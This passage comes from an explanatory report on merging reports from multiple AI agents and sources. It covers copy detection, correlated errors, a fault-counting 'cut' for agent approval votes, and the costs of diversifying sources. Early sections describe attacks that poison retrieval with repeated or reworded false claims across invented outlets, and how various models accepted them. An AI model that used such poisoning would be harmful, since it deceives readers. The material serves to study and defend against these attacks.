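The reports carried the names of different invented outlets. When all three identical reports came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims, so the appearance of several outlets had misled it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more cautious about identical text but accepted every false claim that arrived in three different wordings. With the note, it rejected everything, including the true claims in the test. Three reports from one source should carry about the weight of one report, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had accepted 64% of the false claims on a single report, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than as a reason to count the three reports as one.

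*A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) reports a similar effect of wording. A model adopted a false answer on 22.8% of questions when the passages supporting it differed in wording, and on 4.0% when they were nearly identical.

Repetition had much weaker effects in some experiments. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models give exact repetitions much less weight than the same number of separate messages. Extra copies and paraphrases also made almost no difference in Ross and colleagues' tests, where no document contradicted the right answer. Repetition probably matters most when a claim is disputed, which is also when a developer most needs to rely on the agents' agreement.

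Newer models differ widely in how much weight they give to whether reports share an origin. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, varied whether reports came from one original record or from separate ones. This changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55.0, but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7. GPT-6 Sol followed the sources' past reliability instead, and reversed its choice every time the researchers swapped the sources' track records. The questions had no single right answer, so GPT-6 Sol may have understood where the reports came from and still chosen by reliability. Even so, a developer cannot assume that a capable model will give shared origins much weight.

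The best models can discount related reports correctly if told exactly how the reports are related. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in Shao and colleagues' experiment, but GPT-6 Luna, given the same information, most often answered with its starting probability, as if it had received no reports.

### What agreeing reports cannot reveal

Bara proves that, without such information, nobody can in general tell from the reports alone whether they are copies or independent. Suppose the two answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely at first. Two reports both answer "yes", and each has a 70% chance of being right.

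If the second report is a copy of the first, it adds nothing, and the right confidence in "yes" is 70%. If the reports are independent, both are right with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. Given that they agree, the right confidence is

$$\frac{0.49}{0.49+0.09}\approx 84.5\%$$

A merging rule that sees only the reports receives identical input in both cases, so it has to return the same number. If it returns 70%, it is 14.5 percentage points too low for independent reports. If it returns 84.5%, it is 14.5 points too high for copies. The best compromise is about 77.2%, which is wrong by 7.2 points either way. For two reports that are each right with probability $p$, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee is

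$$\frac{p(1-p)(2p-1)}{2\,[\,p^2+(1-p)^2\,]}$$

When two equally accurate reports agree, a single confidence level can be within about 7.5 points of the right one whether the reports are independent or one is a copy of the other. The error can be larger with more reports. If ten reports of 70% accuracy agree, the right confidence is 70% when nine are copies of the first, but 99.98% when all ten are independent. Any single answer is then off by more than 14 points in at least one of these cases.

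The proof shows that no method based on the reports' wording can work in every case, though similar wording can still be a clue that one text came from another. Bara also tested how badly one common method can fail. The method converts each report's explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups explanations whose numbers are similar, and counts each group as one source.

The test used four reports on each of 200 fictional companies. The four reports came either from one memo or from four separate memos. Independently of this, a program replaced the reports' explanations with standard text that was either similar or dissimilar across the four, and left their revenue estimates unchanged.

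| Change | Effect on the number of sources the method inferred | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| From similar to dissimilar wording | +1.425 | 1.363 to 1.485 |
| From one real origin to four | +0.040 | −0.045 to 0.120 |

When four reports from one memo were worded differently, the method counted them as more than one source, and its 95% intervals contained the true revenue 12.5 percentage points less often. Changing how similar two explanations had to be for the method to merge them did not help. At every setting, it either merged at least 84.6% of the pairs it should have kept apart or separated at least 84.6% of the pairs it should have merged.

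The test's design largely explains why real origins had a small effect. The program that wrote the replacement text never saw the reports, so the text could not carry traces of the memo behind them. Real explanations often carry such traces, for example an unusual figure or a misspelt name. Bara calls the design a deliberately artificial stress test and does not claim that every method based on wording must fail in this way.

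### Detecting copies from shared mistakes

The proof concerns reports on a single question. When two sources have answered many questions, how often they disagree gives more evidence about whether they are independent. For example, two independent sources that are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions will disagree on about 42% of them, while an exact copy never disagrees with its original.

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a method for databases based on the observation that sources sharing an unusual false value have probably copied, whereas sources sharing a true value may both just be accurate. Teachers reason the same way when two students make the same strange mistake in an exam.

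An example with two directories that list when certificates expire shows how strong this evidence is. Each directory gets a fraction $\varepsilon = 0.1$ of dates wrong when it looks them up itself, and there are $n = 20$ equally likely wrong dates. If one directory copies from the other, it copies a fraction $c = 0.8$ of its entries and looks up the rest. Two independent directories show the same wrong date with probability $\varepsilon^2/n$, and a directory and its copier do so with probability $c\varepsilon+(1-c)\varepsilon^2/n$.

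| For one certificate, the directories show | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same right date | 81% | 88.2% | 1.09 |
| The same wrong date | 0.05% | 8.01% | 160 |
| Different dates | 18.95% | 3.79% | 0.2 |

Suppose the directories agree on nine certificates out of ten. If all nine dates are right, multiplying the ratios gives 1.09⁹ × 0.2, or about 0.4, which is slight evidence against copying. If seven are right and two are wrong, the result is about 9,300 to 1 in favour of copying. The directories agree equally often in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the two shared mistakes.

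In practice, nobody knows in advance which dates are wrong, so the method starts with an estimate of the true values. It uses that estimate to look for shared errors, reduces the weight of sources that seem to copy, and estimates the true values again. It repeats these steps until the results stop changing.

Google once set a trap based on the same idea. It invented about 100 nonsense search terms, made an unrelated page the top result for each, and had engineers search for them using Microsoft's browser. In February 2011 Google reported that Bing had begun to show the same pages for some of the terms. Microsoft replied that it learned from the clicks of users who had agreed to share their data, as one signal among many. Either way, Google's ranking had influenced Bing's, and accurate results would not have revealed it. A developer could test search providers similarly by publishing a harmless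 page that contains an invented word. If a provider returns the page but its crawler does not appear in the website's log, the provider may have obtained the page through someone else's index.

Copy detection needs a long record, so it helps little with a single news claim or a new website. It also finds little when the sources are accurate, because copied true values look like independent ones. Two accurate directories might share a data supplier for years without any sign of it until the supplier makes a mistake. If most sources copy the same false value, the method may accept that value as true at the start and never count it as a shared error.

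Mistakes that many people make independently are another problem. If every directory that miscounts a leap year arrives at the same wrong date, there is effectively one possible wrong date instead of 20, and the ratio for a shared wrong date falls from 160 to about 8. This problem is serious for language models. Kim and colleagues found that two models that are both wrong often choose the same wrong answer, so agents may make the same errors because their models are similar, even when they read unrelated documents. The method therefore works better on the sources than on the agents' answers.

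For single news stories, Metales and colleagues propose a different test. Someone who rewrites an article usually keeps its names, places and figures, while a journalist who reports separately tends to add new ones. Their program treats the later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of these details in it are missing from the earlier one. It caught 81–91% of the rewrites by three language models and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. When a model added invented details to its rewrites, the program still caught 74%.

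It did much worse with articles by human journalists. Of 63 pairs of articles that drew on the same source, such as one agency story or press release, it flagged only 11. Journalists who rework a press release often add names and figures of their own, which make the article look independent even if its central claim is not.

Detecting copied articles can help a judge even when the detection is imperfect. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles, grouped the copies they could detect and showed the judge only one article from each group. With phi4 as the judge, 57–67% of the false claims were accepted without this filter. With the filter, phi4 accepted 9% when the attacker had used plain copies, 14% when the copies were rewrites and 34% when the rewrites included invented details.

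A rule that only counts sources is much more vulnerable to missed copies. In a simulation, Metales and colleagues accepted any claim that seemed to come from two separate groups of articles. Their program detects a lightly edited copy 92% of the time, so the chance that it misses at least one of ten copies is 1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 57%. One missed copy looks like a second source, and the rule accepted 57% of the copied false claims. An attacker therefore gains by sending more copies, even if the program catches nearly all of them. If two outlets agree to publish the same lie without copying each other's text, the program has no copy to find, and the rule counts them as two sources.

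## Counting separate evidence paths before acting on a vote

A report's origin generally cannot be determined from its text, but a developer who runs the agents can record what each one reads and check that record before acting on their vote. He and Yu propose a way to do this for agents that approve changes to computer infrastructure, such as deleting a database or granting emergency access. A wrong approval can do lasting damage, so the developer wants to know how many separate failures it would take for a harmful change to pass.

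A data centre operator who keeps three copies of a file puts them in different racks or buildings, because one power failure could cut off access to all three if they shared a rack. He and Yu apply this reasoning to evidence.

### The structural epistemic cut

The developer first lists the faults to guard against, such as a stale metric or a corrupted document, and records which agents each fault could reach, directly or through other sources. The developer then finds the smallest number of faults that together reach enough agents to carry the vote. He and Yu call this number the structural epistemic cut.

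In symbols, let $\mathcal{B}$ be the list of faults and $D(c)$ the set of agents that fault $c$ could reach. Let $\mathcal{W}$ contain every smallest group of agents whose approval is enough, which under a two-of-three rule means every pair. The cut is then

$$\kappa_E=\min\Big\{|C| : C\subseteq\mathcal{B}\ \text{and}\ W\subseteq\bigcup_{c\in C}D(c)\ \text{for some}\ W\in\mathcal{W}\Big\}$$

Here $C$ is a set of faults, $|C|$ is the number of faults in it, and the union contains every agent that at least one of those faults could reach.

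The list always includes a private fault for each agent, such as a misreading, that reaches only that agent. If a decision needs $m$ approvals, $m$ private faults are enough to produce them, so the cut is at most $m$. If one stale reading reaches three of five agents and three approvals are enough, the cut is 1. If three agents with separate sources must all approve, the cut is 3.

For a small group, a program can try every fault alone, then every pair, and so on. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case.

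### Deleting a database replica

In one of He and Yu's example tasks, the proposed action is to delete a replica, a copy of a database that answers some of a company's queries. The safety rule allows this only if no queries are running on the replica and it is less than five seconds behind the original. The replica is one second behind, but three queries are running, so deleting it would be unsafe. Three measurements are available.

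| Measurement | What it shows | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud metric, from Amazon CloudWatch | No active queries | No |
| Network traffic | Active client connections | Yes |
| Database status | Active transactions | Yes |

Suppose deletion needs two approvals out of three. If all three agents read the cloud metric, one fault can affect them all and carry the vote, so the cut is 1. If each agent reads a different measurement, no fault on the list affects more than one agent, so carrying the vote takes at least two faults and the cut is 2. The agents that see connections and transactions should then outvote the one that sees none. A language model might still treat the connections as irrelevant, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

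### Two interfaces to one database

The cut depends on how far back the developer traces the evidence. Suppose two agents must both approve an action, and each gets its figures from a different programming interface, but both interfaces read the same database. If the developer lists only "interface A returns wrong data" and "interface B returns wrong data" as possible faults, each fault reaches one agent and the cut is 2. Adding "the database is wrong" to the list doesn't change the system, but it lowers the cut to 1 because that fault reaches both agents.

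He and Yu prove that adding faults to the list, or discovering that a known fault reaches more agents, can never raise the cut, because any set of faults that could carry the vote before can still carry it. An incomplete list can therefore overstate a group's safety but never understate it.

### Why another voter does not raise the cut

Adding a voter feels like adding protection, but if the number of approvals needed stays the same, it cannot raise the cut. The proof is short:

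1. Suppose the cut is $s$. Some set of $s$ faults then reaches $m$ of the current agents, enough to carry the vote.
2. After a new agent joins, $m$ approvals are still enough, so those same $m$ agents can still carry the vote.
3. The new agent does not change what the others read, so the same $s$ faults still reach them.
4. The smallest sufficient number of faults is therefore still $s$, or less.

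The cut can be smaller than the number of approvals required. In the database example with three separate measurements, the cut is 2. If a fourth agent joins and also reads the cloud metric, an error in that metric can mislead two agents. Two approvals are still enough, so the cut falls to 1.

*Cognitive Admission Control* (He and Yu, 2026) gives an example that starts with a weak group. Agents A and B share a source, agent C has its own, and two approvals are enough. A fourth agent, D, also has its own source. The paper works out the first two rows below, and the other rows follow from the same definition.

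| Arrangement | Approvals needed | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| Add D | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| Replace B with D | 2 of 3 | 2 |
| Keep A, B and C, but require all to approve | 3 of 3 | 2 |
| Add D and require one more approval | 3 of 4 | 2 |

Replacing a shared source raises the cut, which is the smallest number of faults that can make the vote wrong. Raising the vote threshold can also raise the cut. A majority rule raises the threshold automatically as the group grows, so adding agents can raise the cut if they bring separate sources. But if one fault reaches every agent, the cut is 1 for any threshold and any number of voters.

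A higher threshold also blocks more safe actions. If each agent independently rejects 4% of safe actions, a two-of-three vote blocks 0.5% of them, while requiring all three approvals blocks 11.5%.

### What the simulation shows

He and Yu tested the idea in a simulation with 1,000 invented tasks. The program activated one fault at a time and randomly decided whether the fault misled each agent it reached. The table shows how often the simulated agents approved an unsafe action while a fault was active.

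| Arrangement | Two of three must approve | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, shared evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models, shared evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

The simulation used no language model, and its outcome follows from the programmed assumptions. Suppose a fault misleads each agent it reaches 90% of the time, and agents it does not reach err 4% of the time. With shared evidence, the fault reaches all three agents, and a two-of-three vote fails 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2% of the time. With separate evidence, the fault reaches only one agent, so the vote fails only if at least one of the other two also errs. The failure rate is then about 7.1%. If all three agents must approve, the failure rates are 72.9% with shared evidence and 0.1% with separate evidence.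 The results from these illustrative rates nearly match the table, so the simulation checks that the program works but provides little evidence about real agents.

The comparison between models is even less informative, because it left out faults that affect a whole model family. The "different models" in the simulation therefore differed in little more than name. Real models do share errors, as Hossain and colleagues' panel of judges showed, and using different models may remove some of them.

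In faulted two-of-three votes with one model, the agents disagreed 25.8% of the time when they shared evidence and 90.8% of the time when their evidence was separate. This difference also follows from the assumptions, but it is useful in practice because separate evidence makes a hidden fault more likely to produce a split vote, which a developer can investigate before acting.

He and Yu specified a benchmark to test how real models behave, but their paper reports no model results. The benchmark has 120 tasks, 80 with an unsafe proposal and 40 with a safe one. Each task has three packages of evidence, any of which is enough to reach the right decision if it is accurate. On the unsafe tasks, only the first package is false. The protocol runs each of the four arrangements in the table five times on every task, which would separate the effect of using different models from the effect of using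 different evidence.

The follow-up papers do not supply them either. *Cognitive Admission Control* tests its software in simulated database failovers, where a standby database takes over from the main one. In one scenario, three sources approve a harmful failover because of a shared fault. The system allowed the failover in all 30 trials without a check on the cut, and in none when the rule required a cut of at least 2. It also completed all 30 trials in which the sources were separate and the failover was safe. Because He and Yu supplied the correct list of dependencies, the trials show that software can enforce the rule but do not show whether it can discover which sources are related.

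### The same cut can hide very different risks

A cut of 2 means that no single listed fault can get an unsafe action approved by itself. For this to hold, He and Yu assume that every wrong approval traces back to a listed fault, that the record includes every agent each fault can reach, and that approving an unsafe action is always an error. The number of faults actually needed may be higher than the cut, because an agent that reads a false metric might notice that something is wrong.

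The certificate example shows that the cut is not a probability. In the table, the rate of wrong pages stays at 5%, as in that example, while the rate at which agents misread a correct page varies.

| Reading error rate | Vote of three fails, shared page (cut 1) | Vote of three fails, separate pages (cut 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7% | 5.7% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 1.0% |

Raising the cut from 1 to 2 removes about four-fifths of failures when the agents read accurately, but only about a quarter when they often misread, so a developer who compares two systems by their cuts alone could easily choose the worse one.

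### Recording what each agent actually read

A plan may assign three separate sources, but agents do not always follow it. If the network log is unavailable, an agent might fall back on the cloud metric that another agent is already using. He and Yu therefore calculate the cut twice, once from the planned sources when choosing the agents and again from the sources they actually used.

The second check happens after the vote. If the agents reject the action, the system stops. If they approve it, the system uses its logs to trace each agent's evidence back through tools and documents to the listed faults, and then calculates the cut. If the cut is too low, the system blocks the action. The developer must then replace a shared source or change the rule and collect new votes.

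*Cognitive Admission Control* specifies a receipt for each piece of evidence. For the cloud metric, its main fields could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The replica has no active queries |
| Type of evidence | Live database measurement |
| Source | CloudWatch query metric |
| Scope | This replica only |
| Time of observation | 14:02:10 |
| Version of the system observed | Configuration 318 |
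| Dependencies | Metrics collector and metrics database |
| Signature | Monitoring service |

The time matters because a true reading can become false before the system acts. In one example policy, He and Yu accept a measurement of the replica's delay for only two seconds. The type matters too, because a signed report on a database's configuration cannot show whether queries are running now. A signature proves who issued the receipt and that nobody has altered it since, but the metric can still be wrong.

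The paper's prototype checks small groups of receipts quickly, taking about 70 milliseconds to search twelve receipts for one requirement. For larger sets, it returns "unknown" without searching, which blocks the action.

Records also help the developer choose sources in advance. *Before Agents Act* (He and Yu, 2026) describes two monitoring services that cost one cent per query and a direct database query that costs ten. Both services get their data through the same proxy server, which has stalled, so they return the same old reading. Together they are the cheapest pair, at two cents, but have a cut of 1 when both sources must agree. Pairing one service with the direct query costs eleven cents and has a cut of 2.

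In the simulation, choosing the cheapest sources without considering shared faults produced a pair or group with too low a cut in 738 of 1,200 cases. That share depends on how the simulation generated its cases. But the same problem is plausible outside the simulation, because services that reuse someone else's data can often charge less than those that collect their own.

### Treating unknown dependencies as shared

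Missing dependency records are dangerous because a program can easily read an empty list as "no dependencies", which would make the agent with the poorest records look the most independent. He and Yu instead assume that a source with unknown dependencies is exposed to every fault in the shared infrastructure. *Cognitive Admission Control* is stricter and rejects any source whose exposure is unknown.

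Suppose one agent reads the cloud metric, another reads the network traffic, and nobody knows where the third got its figures. Under the cautious rule, a fault in the cloud metric might reach both the first and third agents. Two approvals are enough to act, so that single fault could decide the vote, and the cut is 1. If the developer finds a log showing that the third agent read the database status directly, the cut returns to 2. Requiring all three approvals would also raise the cut to 2, even without the log.

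The cautious rule can block a safe action when the sources are separate but the records that would show this are missing. It is reasonable for deleting a database, but probably too strict for an agent that drafts a summary for a person to check. It also works only when the developer knows that a record is incomplete, so a log that looks complete but omits a shared supplier does not trigger it.

### Giving related reports less weight

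The cut suits decisions to approve or block an action. When the merging rule estimates a number or chooses the best-supported answer, the same records can help it avoid counting one origin several times. Bara derives a discount by dividing the effective number of reports by the actual number. Each of $m$ equally accurate reports from one origin then gets the weight $1/(1+\rho(m-1))$, where $\rho$ is again the correlation between their errors.

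Suppose three agents use the cloud metric and conclude that the replica is idle, while two agents with separate sources conclude that it is busy. A simple vote gives "idle" a 3–2 win. If the correlation among the first three reports is 0.6, each gets a weight of 1/2.2 = 0.45. Together they count as 1.36 reports, so "busy" wins with 2.

A developer who doesn't know the correlation can still calculate the value at which the result changes. The two sides tie when $3/(1+2\rho)=2$, which gives $\rho=0.25$. If the developer is confident that reports from the same metric are more correlated than that, the exact value doesn't affect the decision. The weights are only approximate for yes-or-no votes like this one.

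In Bara's experiment with company memos, a rule that used the discount avoided most of the overconfidence caused by treating the reports as independent. Its 95% intervals contained the true revenue between 85% and 94% of the time, even with 32 reports on one memo. The intervals were still somewhat too narrow because this version of the rule did not allow for repeated reading errors, and we can't tell from records of the source how similarly the agents misread it.

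When the dependence between reports is unknown, Bara recommends combining them conservatively and points to covariance intersection, an engineering method that does not assume errors are independent. Suppose two agents estimate a server's load, each with a typical error of 5 units. If their errors were independent, the average would have a typical error of about 3.5 units. Covariance intersection keeps the typical error at 5, since the second estimate might be a copy of the first. This avoids false confidence but loses the benefit of a second source when it is independent.

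### When the records or the list are wrong

Logs usually cover only the developer's own system. They can show that one agent called Serper and another called SerpApi, but not that both services return Google's results. The cut would then be too high, even though the log was accurate. Developers can ask suppliers about their data, but a supplier may not know its own suppliers' sources, or may refuse to name them.

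Records can also be false. Bara points out that if a system gives more influence to independent evidence, participants gain by hiding what they have in common. A company might describe two data feeds it sells as separate although both come from one database. Cryptographic proofs might eventually let a supplier show that two feeds share no recorded origin without naming the origins, but they could not rule out a shared origin that nobody recorded. Designing a system in which nobody gains from lying about sources remains an open problem.

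A developer can check part of the record by planting a harmless error in one source during a test. If an agent repeats the error when the record shows that it does not use that source, the record is incomplete. If the agent does not repeat the error, the record may still be incomplete, because the agent may have read the false value and ignored it.

The most serious gaps may be faults nobody thought to list. All three database measurements could be accurate and still describe the wrong replica if the agents looked up its address in the same outdated inventory. Adding that inventory to the list reduces the cut from 2 to 1, as does adding a fault in the language model if all three agents run on the same one. Even without a shared component, several agents can fail on the same difficult case, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for separately written programs. The method counts those failures as separate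 private faults, although they tend to occur together.

A longer list only partly solves the problem. If the developer traces dependencies far enough, the agents will nearly always share something, such as the wording of the task or the program that starts them. Listing every such fault gives almost every group a cut of 1, so the cut no longer helps in choosing between groups. He and Yu therefore define the cut relative to an explicit list. A developer who reports a cut should always publish the list with it, because other people can check "a cut of 2 for faults in the three monitoring systems" but not "two independent sources".

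Measuring errors on past or simulated decisions can reveal shared causes that no record contains. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) argues that developers should measure how many agents endorse the same invalid action in bad cases, not just on average. Suppose that, in 99% of tests with seven agents, at most three approve the same harmful action. A rule that requires four approvals would then let a harmful action through in about 1% of those tests, whatever caused the agents to agree. This estimate holds only for similar tasks, and measuring such rare failures well takes many test cases.

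## What diversification costs and how to test whether it pays

Even a well-documented set of separate sources may not be worth having. Every run costs money, and someone has to build and maintain the extra tools. A slow source may delay merging, and agents that read different things disagree more often.

### Search fees and tokens

The searches themselves are cheap. Brave's *Getting started*, Tavily's *Credits & Pricing* and Firecrawl's *Pricing* list prices for search alone. Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI and Google list fees for the search tools built into their models.

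| Provider | Dollars per 1,000 searches | Date of price |
|---|---|---|
| Brave | 5 | November 2026 |
| Tavily, basic search | 8, or 5 on the largest standard plan | May 2026 |
| Firecrawl | 7.60 on the smallest paid plan, 1.98 on the next | October 2026 |
| OpenAI | 10 | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | 10 | November 2026 |
| Google | 14, after 5,000 free searches a month | August 2026 |

The Firecrawl figures assume that the developer uses the whole monthly allowance. Google charges for every query, and one request to Gemini can trigger several.

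The developer also pays for the tokens the model reads, which usually cost much more. Selvam and Ghosh recorded how many searches and tokens their agent used per question. The next table shows what those runs would cost with GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model than theirs, at OpenAI's standard price of $2 per million input tokens. It counts every token as ordinary input, although output tokens cost five times as much and cached input tokens cost a twentieth as much. It also leaves out the cost of the page-reading service.

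| Provider | Searches | Search fees | Tokens | Token cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave | 2.29 | 1.1 cents | 59,627 | 11.9 cents | 13.1 cents |
| Tavily | 2.74 | 2.2 cents | 54,156 | 10.8 cents | 13.0 cents |
| Firecrawl | 2.51 | 0.5 cents | 57,979 | 11.6 cents | 12.1 cents |

Three runs on Brave would cost about 39 cents per question, and one run on each provider about 38 cents. A developer who already pays for three runs can therefore use a different provider for each for about the same price. The provider's price matters more with a very cheap model. GPT-6 Luna's tokens cost a twentieth as much as Sol's, so Tavily's search fees would be about four times the cost of the tokens.

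A developer who splits the searches can lose a volume discount. At these prices, 100,000 searches a month would cost about $350 on Firecrawl alone and about $490 if the developer divided them evenly among the three providers.

Shared inputs can also be cheaper because of prompt caching, which lets a model reuse text it has already processed. Anthropic estimates that a research paper takes about 125,000 tokens. If three runs of Claude Opus 5.5 each read a different paper once, the reading costs $1.50. If they read the same paper, it costs 62.5 cents to process and store it in the first run and 2.5 cents in each of the others, or 67.5 cents in total. This saving requires the later runs to start after the first has stored the paper, and the paper to come at the start of the prompt. For an average web page of 2,500 tokens, the saving is less than two cents.

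### Maintenance, delay and disagreements

Each new source needs an adapter and an account, and someone has to fix or replace the connection when the supplier changes or closes its service. Coding agents have made separately written tools cheap to produce, but every version still needs testing, and all of them need updating when the specification changes. These costs are mostly fixed. Suppose two extra sources cost $500 a month to maintain and lower the failure rate by two percentage points. Each avoided failure then costs $25 if the agents run 1,000 tasks a month, but $500 if they run only 50.

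Running agents in parallel adds little time, but a merging rule that needs every answer must wait for the slowest run. Xu, Tian and Jiang (2026) measured this delay in *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using GAIA, a benchmark of research and computer tasks. Their system made three attempts at each task with different strategies, and a judge chose among the answers. On the easiest of GAIA's three difficulty levels, waiting for all three attempts took 338 seconds on average, compared with 224 seconds when the judge considered only the first two valid answers. The judge used only 4–5% of the time and tokens.

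Taking the first two answers to arrive is riskier when the agents have different sources, because it tends to exclude the same source each time. If the issuing body's register is the slowest to load, the answer from the agent that reads it may rarely be counted.

Handling disagreements can cost more than all the runs together. In the certificate example, each source is wrong on 5% of tasks and each agent misreads a correct source 10% of the time. The table gives the results for three agents answering yes or no.

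| | One shared source | Three independent sources |
|---|---|---|
| Agents disagree | 25.7% | 37.2% |
| Majority vote fails | 7.7% | 5.7% |
| System fails if a person correctly settles every disagreement | 5.1% | 0.3% |

When agents use separate sources, a wrong page usually splits the vote instead of producing a unanimous error. Separate sources therefore help far more when a careful reviewer settles disagreements than when the majority answer is accepted. But the reviewer has to settle 37 disagreements in every 100 tasks. At $5 each, review costs about $186, compared with $38 for the runs at the prices above. A developer could reserve review for tasks where a mistake is expensive.

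### Four versions of the certificate example

The drop from 7.7% to 5.7% depends on the added sources being independent of the first and just as accurate. If either condition fails, most of the drop can disappear, or it can become an increase.

In all four cases below, a wrong source always misleads the agent that reads it, reading errors are independent, and a majority vote decides. If a source is wrong with probability $s$, its reader errs with probability

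$$e=s+0.1(1-s)$$

With one shared source, the vote fails on 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 = 7.7% of tasks, as in the original example.

With three independent sources that are each wrong 5% of the time, each agent errs on 14.5% of tasks. At least two agents err on the same task 5.7% of the time (3 × 0.145² × 0.855 + 0.145³).

If the two added sources are wrong 12% of the time, the agents that read them each err on 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.1 = 20.8% of tasks. The vote fails if both of these agents err, or if exactly one of them errs along with the first agent. This happens on 0.208² + 2 × 0.145 × 0.208 × 0.792 = 9.1% of tasks, so the vote does worse than with one shared source.

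In the last case, all three sources are again wrong 5% of the time, but a shared origin, such as a mistaken press release, accounts for four of those five percentage points. All three agents fail when the origin is wrong. When it is right, each source is still wrong on 0.01/0.96 = 1.04% of tasks, the agent reading it errs on 10.9%, and the vote fails on 3.3%. Overall, the vote fails on 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.033 = 7.2% of tasks.

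| Sources for the three agents | Vote fails |
|---|---|
| One shared source, wrong 5% of the time | 7.7% |
| Three independent sources, each wrong 5% of the time | 5.7% |
| The first source and two independent ones wrong 12% of the time | 9.1% |
| Three sources wrong 5% of the time, mostly because of a shared origin | 7.2% |

With these agents, adding two independent sources helps only if those sources are wrong less than about 9% of the time. If the agents misread a correct source only 1% of the time, the limit rises to about 17%, so agents that read more accurately can benefit from less reliable sources.

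A developer could also run more agents on the original source. Five such agents fail on 5.8% of tasks, almost the same rate as three agents with three good sources. But the two extra runs would cost about 26 cents per question at the earlier prices, while the separate sources cost almost nothing beyond their maintenance.

### Gains from running agents again

If three agents with three sources outperform one agent with one source, the improvement may come from the extra runs. A result from the forecasting company FutureSearch shows how easily a developer could credit the wrong cause.

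*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents predicted events from late 2025. The agents researched each question in a stored set of about 10,100 web pages, which kept later information out. The table gives the Brier scores (lower is better) on 1,367 questions and the cost of each run.

| Forecast | Brier score | Cost per question |
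|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, first run | 0.130 | $0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second run | 0.130 | $0.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.141 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.152 | $0.24 |
| Average of the four | 0.125 | $1.64 |

The last cost is the sum of the other four. The average of the four agents' runs beat every individual run, although all four searched the same stored pages with the same tools. If each agent had used a different search provider, the developers might have attributed the gain to the providers. The runs used three different models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, and Liptay and colleagues do not give a score for the average of the two Opus runs alone.

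Some improvement from averaging is guaranteed by arithmetic. For forecasts $f_1,\dots,f_n$ with average $\bar f$, and an outcome $y$ that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not,

$$\frac1n\sum_i(f_i-y)^2-(\bar f-y)^2=\frac1n\sum_i(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

The right-hand side measures how far apart the forecasts are and is never negative. The averaged forecast therefore always scores at least as well as the mean of its members' scores, even if their errors are strongly correlated. Here the members' mean score was 0.138 and the averaged forecast scored 0.125. Comparing the averaged forecast with the best member is more informative, because it is not guaranteed to beat that member.

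Repeated runs can also find different evidence. In one case, Opus had to forecast whether Brazil's lower house would approve a long-delayed environmental bill. The first run made 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure and missed that Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate summit, which gave the government a reason to pass the bill. The second run found this through a broader search. FutureSearch's *Run agents twice for fun and profit* uses the case to recommend repeated runs, with a reviewer to reconcile the results. The bill passed, but the new evidence had raised the forecast only from 30% to 35% because the agent gave it too little weight.

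On 200 questions chosen for their difficulty, eight Opus runs all gave probabilities on the wrong side of 50% for 89 questions and on the right side for 36. On the rest, they were divided or exactly at 50%. More runs would probably not have corrected the 89 wrong forecasts. A new source might have corrected them if the stored pages lacked the necessary information. But Liptay and colleagues say that some questions may have been too hard, and that some outcomes may have been unlikely on any reasonable reading of the evidence.

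FutureSearch also built a forecaster that combined several techniques, including averaging runs and correcting habitual biases. It scored 0.119 for $1.68 per question, almost the same price as the four runs. Improving the method therefore helped more than plain averaging at a similar price, although Liptay and colleagues warn that they may have fitted this forecaster too closely to the questions.

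The advantage over the best single model was smaller on a newer set of 2,386 questions. FutureSearch reports a score of 0.116 for its own system and 0.120 for Claude Opus 5, with overlapping 95% intervals. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes the benchmark's results, excludes the FutureSearch entry from its model comparison because the entry combines several agent runs.

### A fair test

A fair test varies the models and the inputs separately. A developer with three models and three sources could run each of the nine combinations three times per question, for 27 runs, and sort the runs into groups afterwards.

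| Group of three runs | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Same model, same source | The gain from running again |
| Different models, same source | The effect of changing models |
| Same model, different sources | The effect of changing inputs |
| Different models, different sources | Whether the two effects add up |

The developer should repeat the same-source runs for every source, because if one new source is better than the others, three runs on it may beat a mixture. Each group needs the same budget in dollars as well as the same number of runs, since prices differ. The developer should fix the merging rule before anyone sees the results, because if they try several rules, they will probably find one that favours the preferred group.

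A test needs to try each model with each source, because the best model can depend on the evidence it is given. Liptay and colleagues compared agents that did their own research with the same models reading research summaries prepared by someone else.

| Model | Own research | Supplied summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
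| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

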